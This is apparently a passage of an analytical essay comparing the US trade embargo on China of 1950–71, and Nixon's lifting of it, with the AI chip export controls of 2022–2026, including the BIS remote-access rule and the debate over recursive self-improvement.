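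The Third Front, China's largest self-reliance programme of the 1960s, had a military cause. It was a crash effort, begun in 1964, to put the economy on a war footing. Batson (2020), in *China's security fears and the Cold War economy*, writes that other Chinese leaders had little desire for another of Mao's industrial campaigns until the United States stepped up its intervention in Vietnam that year and they began to fear an invasion.

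By 1970, the American ban kept little technology from China beyond what the allied CoCom lists already covered. The CIA judged that year that Western Europe and Japan matched the United States in most goods outside those lists. It expected China to buy only a small volume of advanced American equipment if Washington lifted its own controls. The ban may have mattered more in the early 1950s, when the allies' controls were also strict and China had to accept Soviet designs.

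### How Nixon ended it

Nixon began easing the embargo on 23 July 1969, when the Treasury let Americans travelling abroad buy up to $100 worth of Chinese goods, provided they did not resell them. In December it removed the $100 limit, let individuals, museums and universities import Chinese items, and allowed American-owned firms abroad to conduct most trade with China. American firms still could not export anything to China or import Chinese goods commercially, and no one could use dollar accounts for trade with China.

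The CIA described these steps as partly a signal that Washington wanted better relations. China's official response was negative, and in April 1970 Zhou said that China did not intend to trade with American enterprises in Japan. China's shops in Hong Kong were more welcoming, advertising for English-speaking clerks, filling their windows with luxury goods and offering mail order.

On 14 April 1971, the day Zhou received a visiting American table tennis team in Beijing, Nixon announced that he would end the embargo. He planned to let China use dollars, to let American oil companies fuel most ships and aircraft travelling to and from China, and to let American ships carry Chinese cargo between foreign ports. He also ordered a list of non-strategic goods that firms could export without individual licences. The list, which the White House published on 10 June, included farm products, fertiliser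 and household appliances. The administration opened commercial imports from China at the same time, which made ordinary trade legal in both directions.

Nixon could do all this without Congress because the ban consisted of licensing rules and Treasury regulations. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told him that lifting it would help by "removing obstacles to personal and commercial contacts". Gray adds that Nixon wanted to use the opening to put pressure on Moscow and Hanoi while he tried to end the Vietnam War. The embargo was of some use to him here because it covered almost everything, so he could make a friendly gesture with a tourist allowance that cost the United States nothing. But Truman had not imposed it for that purpose, and the benefit was small compared with two decades of lost trade.

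### What stayed in force

Sources disagree on when the embargo ended because Washington lifted it in stages. Hufbauer and colleagues date it to 1949–70, and Gray gives both 1971 and 1972. The best date for the end of the near-total ban is June 1971. By the time Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, Washington had put China under the same export controls as the Soviet Union. It did not allow American ships and airlines to travel to China until November 1972.

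The dispute over frozen assets took much longer to settle. Holliday and Hardt report that the United States was holding $76.5 million of Chinese assets, while Americans had claims of about $197 million against China for property it had taken. Under an agreement signed in May 1979, China promised to pay $80.5 million, about 41 cents on the dollar, and the United States agreed to unfreeze the same amount. Congress had also denied China normal tariff rates since 1951 and did not approve them until January 1980.

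CoCom's lists continued to apply to China after the US embargo ended, until 1994. In a 1968 review, shortly before Nixon's first steps, CoCom members had eased the controls on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe but largely kept those on China. This brought back a China differential, meaning stricter controls on China than on the Soviet bloc.

### Trade after the embargo

In July 1970 the CIA forecast that two-way trade might reach $100–470 million a year if the United States removed all its unilateral controls, but that even the lower figure would probably take several years unless political relations improved sharply. Relations did improve sharply, and trade passed $900 million in 1974. The CIA had expected grain to make up at most about half of American exports, but farm goods made up over 80 per cent of them from 1972 to 1974. When China cut its grain purchases in 1975, total trade halved.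 China did buy some technology, including eight complete ammonia plants for more than $200 million, but at first it mainly wanted food and cotton.

Gray writes that US–China trade grew by 37,000 per cent between 1972 and 1980, from $12.9 million to $4.8 billion. The starting figure is much too low by official American statistics, which put trade in 1972 at about $96 million. From that base, trade grew by about 4,900 per cent.

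He also claims that removing the embargo "transformed the Chinese economy". Trade with the United States was still only about $1.1 billion in 1978, seven years after Nixon lifted the ban. It reached $4.8 billion two years later, after Mao's successors had decided to import foreign equipment on a large scale.

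## The embargo in arguments over AI chips, 2022–2026

The AI chip controls are far narrower than the embargo of 1950. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, but most other trade has stayed legal. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls and has widened them several times. In October 2023 it extended licence requirements to 43 more countries, to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through subsidiaries abroad. In December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025).

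The US government has also loosened the controls at times. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. By August it was allowing sales again, reportedly because China had eased its own restrictions on critical minerals. It has since licensed sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip.

The latest restriction took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could rent time on them in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The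 rule also covers Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so a data centre could serve Chinese customers with about 760 H100s before this part of the rule applied. Linked sites are counted together towards the threshold.

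The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Chip factories outside China face stricter checks on whose designs they produce. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government never enforced. It is an interim final rule, so it binds firms while BIS takes comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

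The new rule resembles the Treasury's half of the old embargo more than Commerce's half in that it depends on who the customer is, and the chips may never enter China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

### Who cites the embargo

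Writers looking for a precedent for the chip controls usually choose CoCom's controls on the Soviet bloc. Kilcrease (2026), in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, assessed 20 cases of American economic pressure, not including the China embargo. She rated the Cold War technology controls "mixed" and the controls on China's AI and chip industries a "success", because they have badly hurt China's technology development. But she doubts that they will last, because enforcement is poor and they may speed up Chinese innovation.

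Gray starts from the embargo and uses it as a warning. In his account, Washington could lead its allies to adopt strict controls because they depended on it for security and trusted its institutions, and because China was economically weak. He thinks those conditions no longer hold. Britain resisted the embargo partly to protect Hong Kong, and today, he writes, "Every country has its Hong Kong", meaning some trade with China that it will not give up. He adds that Washington has wasted its influence by threatening allies, such as Denmark over Greenland and Spain over military bases.

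Gray's argument about the present is persuasive, but he overstates how well Cold War policy worked. He writes that it "yielded outsized returns", while Hufbauer and colleagues gave the embargo 2 points out of 16. Japan joined the strictest controls only under heavy pressure, and the China differential lasted about five years. If allied support was this weak even when the United States was at its strongest, Gray is right to advise expecting less of allies, but the present differs less from the past than he suggests.

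He also argues that the embargo still shapes Beijing's thinking. He thinks China's leaders assume that the United States would use its economic power against them again, so they try to make China less dependent on foreign technology. This is plausible, but the Chinese statements he quotes, such as a 2015 industrial plan that calls China "highly dependent on foreign countries" for core technologies, are about dependence in general and do not mention the 1950s.

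Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that Chinese policy discussions of chip controls tend to focus on ChinCom, though they quote no Chinese writer who does this. They argue that CoCom was for long-term competition with another superpower, while ChinCom was a punishment for China's part in the Korean War. They think Washington now sees China much as it saw the Soviet Union in the 1950s, which would make CoCom the better precedent.

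By 1954 American planners wanted the embargo to slow China's industrialisation, and delay is also the main purpose of the chip controls. The embargo is therefore relevant to the debate over chips, even though China was not yet a technological rival.

Galeev and Sastry judge that CoCom "worked", but they call its results mixed even under nearly ideal conditions, and they expect less from controls today. They recommend better tracking of chips after sale and stronger co-operation between governments.

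Some American politicians want something close to a new embargo. Lind and Mastanduno quote Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Missouri Republican, who said, "We've got to stop everything going to China." In the remarks they quote, he argued that the American trade deficit helps China pay for its armed forces and detention camps. He did not cite the embargo of the 1950s, which would have been an awkward precedent because China continued its military build-up under it.

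### Which lessons of CoCom apply to China

The first of three lessons Lind and Mastanduno draw from CoCom is that export controls grow. President Joe Biden's administration promised a "small yard" of restricted technology behind a "high fence", but officials find it hard to limit the restrictions because civilian technology has military uses, foreign crises lead to calls for punishment, and politicians accuse each other of weakness. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the administration restricted sales to six Chinese aerospace firms.

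The embargo is a more dramatic example of the effect of a crisis, since the Korean War turned a short list of American controls into a near-total ban. But allied controls on China loosened after the armistice, so the lesson about the growth of controls applies much better to the United States than to its allies.

Their second lesson is that banned technology still reaches the buyer, and the outcome depends heavily on how well the buyer can use it. The CIA said in 1982 that the Soviet Union had obtained about 75 per cent of its militarily significant Western technology through its intelligence services. The Pentagon calculated that such acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years within a decade. Even so, Soviet industry struggled to copy and spread what it obtained. Galeev and Sastry describe Soviet organisations, including a truck factory and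 the Olympic committee, competing for the same IBM computer.

Leakage was just as common under the China embargo, when traders sent Western steel to China through Poland. It may be harder to stop now because chips are small enough to smuggle in a shoebox, and Chinese firms can rent chips abroad without moving them across a border. Journalists have reported that $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips reached China during Trump's second term.

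The Soviet Union's difficulty in using foreign technology is a poor guide to how well China can use it. Chinese factories made lasting use of the training they received from the Soviets in the 1950s. Lind and Mastanduno point out that, more recently, Chinese firms have come to dominate the solar panel and battery industries after learning from foreign companies.

The third lesson, that controls cause quarrels among allies, fits the China embargo best. CoCom lasted more than four decades despite its disputes, but Britain abandoned the China differential in 1957. A conflict like the Fruehauf case of 1965 arose again in the 1980s, when the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline and European governments told the firms to carry out their contracts.

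The US government has more power over foreign firms now than it had during the embargo. In the Fruehauf case it relied on an American parent company to control a French subsidiary, and a French court could put someone else in charge of the subsidiary. Today it claims control over foreign chips and machines made with American technology, and almost no advanced chip factory can run without American tools or software. A court could order a European company to deliver, but it could not supply those tools. Over time, though, foreign firms may design American parts out of their products. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005, which Lind and Mastanduno attribute to such export controls.

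They therefore oppose reviving CoCom, because a formal body would make governments choose publicly between Washington and their largest trading partner. Galeev and Sastry, by contrast, want stronger multilateral institutions. ChinCom's record partly supports both positions, since it produced common lists quickly during a war but could not keep its members together after the war ended and Britain had decided to leave.

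### The dispute in late 2026

In December 2026 the main argument was about how soon AI might improve itself. "Recursive self-improvement" means using AI to build better AI. In its full form, which does not yet exist, models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group's research note *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) sets out the two sides.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and many supporters of tight controls think full self-improvement by AI may be months away and could give the leader a decisive advantage. The United States has more computing power than China, and they argue that it should protect that lead while it matters most. A second argument, about safety, is that if the technology is dangerous enough for American companies to slow down, they can do so without falling behind only if China slows down too.

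Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, and others who oppose tighter chip controls expect AI self-improvement to be another step in ordinary development. They argue that such controls would push China to make its own chips sooner, while selling to China would keep it dependent on American compute. This resembles the 1949 "foot in the door" argument for trading with China. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips, but that does not make the argument wrong.

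Rhodium estimated how each policy would change the gap between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the first scenario, Trump bargains with China and directs Chinese demand for remote access through large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress strictly enforce the rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The results for 2030 depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

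| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in every column, but that comparison assumes the policy does not affect Chinese production. If Huang is completely right, strict controls make China's chip industry grow quickly, bargaining would have kept it slow, and the lead in 2030 is 5 to 1 either way. The United States would still have had a larger lead in 2027 with strict controls, which is what matters to people who expect a short critical period. After 2030 the advantage would shift to bargaining, because strict controls would have left China with a stronger chip industry.

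So the two camps can accept the same numbers and still disagree, because they care about different years. A ratio also doesn't show how much compute is enough. Lind and Mastanduno warn that a rival can be dangerous even if its technology is only good enough, as the Soviet Union was.

It is also uncertain how much controls cause self-reliance. Huawei released a phone in 2023 with an advanced Chinese-made chip, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model trained with fewer and weaker chips than its American rivals used. These successes show that China could advance under controls, but not that it would have advanced more slowly without them. The industrial plan that Gray quotes was already seven years old when the AI chip controls began, so the controls probably added urgency and money to an effort that China was already making.

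Several writers want to restrict only some technology. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, supports "selective" decoupling. He would stop sales of the most sophisticated AI chips, though he accepts that such restrictions have led Beijing to spend more on its chip industry and to restrict its own exports. He rejects a complete break, which he says would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. It would also remove a reason for China not to invade Taiwan, since China would have less trade to lose from sanctions. American officials similarly worried in 1949 that severe restrictions would leave them nothing to bargain with.

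*A Silicon Curtain Is Descending Across the Semiconductor World* (Cytera, 2026) warns that breaking all ties would encourage China to become self-reliant. It describes a partial separation already under way, in which trade in older chips continues while advanced research moves into groups of allied countries. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and recommends that Washington combine targeted controls with steady investment in domestic research.

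Rhodium expects an inconsistent policy that falls between its two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

### Then and now

| | China embargo, 1950–71 | AI chip controls, 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods covered | Nearly all trade in both directions, plus Chinese assets | Advanced AI chips, the means to make them, and some remote use |
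| Size of the US economy relative to China's | About 13 or 14 times | About 1.5 times |
| Outside supplier | The Soviet Union until 1960, and increasingly US allies | None for the most advanced chips and machines |
| Allied agreement | Common lists, stricter for China until 1957; no ally copied the full ban | Separate arrangements with a few key suppliers |
| China's power to retaliate | Small | Large, especially through critical minerals |
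| Main aim | Punishment and delay, then a bargaining tool under Nixon | Delay, and at times a bargaining tool |

(The older size ratio comes from the cost figures of Hufbauer and colleagues, which imply a Chinese GNP of about $21 billion when America's was a little under $300 billion. The recent one uses market exchange rates.)

China's lack of an outside supplier is the best reason to expect more from the chip controls than from the embargo. No country outside the American alliance system can supply China with advanced chips today as the Soviet Union once supplied it with heavy equipment. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. China has other ways to learn, however. Galeev and Sastry note that it has recruited specialists from ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, while the Soviet Union rarely attracted Western engineers.

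The narrow range of goods covered by the chip controls also helps. According to the CIA's old estimates, the embargo mostly cost China money rather than access to goods. The chip controls have roughly the opposite effect, since China earns plenty of dollars but cannot freely buy the chips. That design is better for delaying one technology, and it requires allies to give up much less trade.

The controls are much harder to make effective now that China's economy is closer in size to that of the United States. China can afford to develop substitutes, support firms that lose money and use older chips in larger numbers. Lind and Mastanduno cite an estimate that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's weaker H800 chips to do the work of 1,000 H100s. In 1953 China could not have made up for the machines it was denied by buying three times as many less capable ones.

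Allied agreement is harder to assess. The United States needs the cooperation of only a handful of governments, chiefly those of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas ChinCom had fifteen members. But these governments have more to lose, since China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, while trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade. Without a common body, governments also act at different times, and Chinese firms have used the delays between American and allied announcements to stockpile equipment.

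China had nothing the United States badly needed in the 1950s, but its power to retaliate has since changed American policy. In 2025, it reportedly got the H20 chip restriction lifted within months by easing its limits on mineral exports.

The H20 deal also shows a conflict between using the controls to bargain with China and using them to delay it. Nixon could give up parts of the embargo as a friendly gesture because they had little remaining effect on China's access to technology. Advanced chips are useful to China, however, so each one that Washington trades away reduces the delay the controls are meant to cause.
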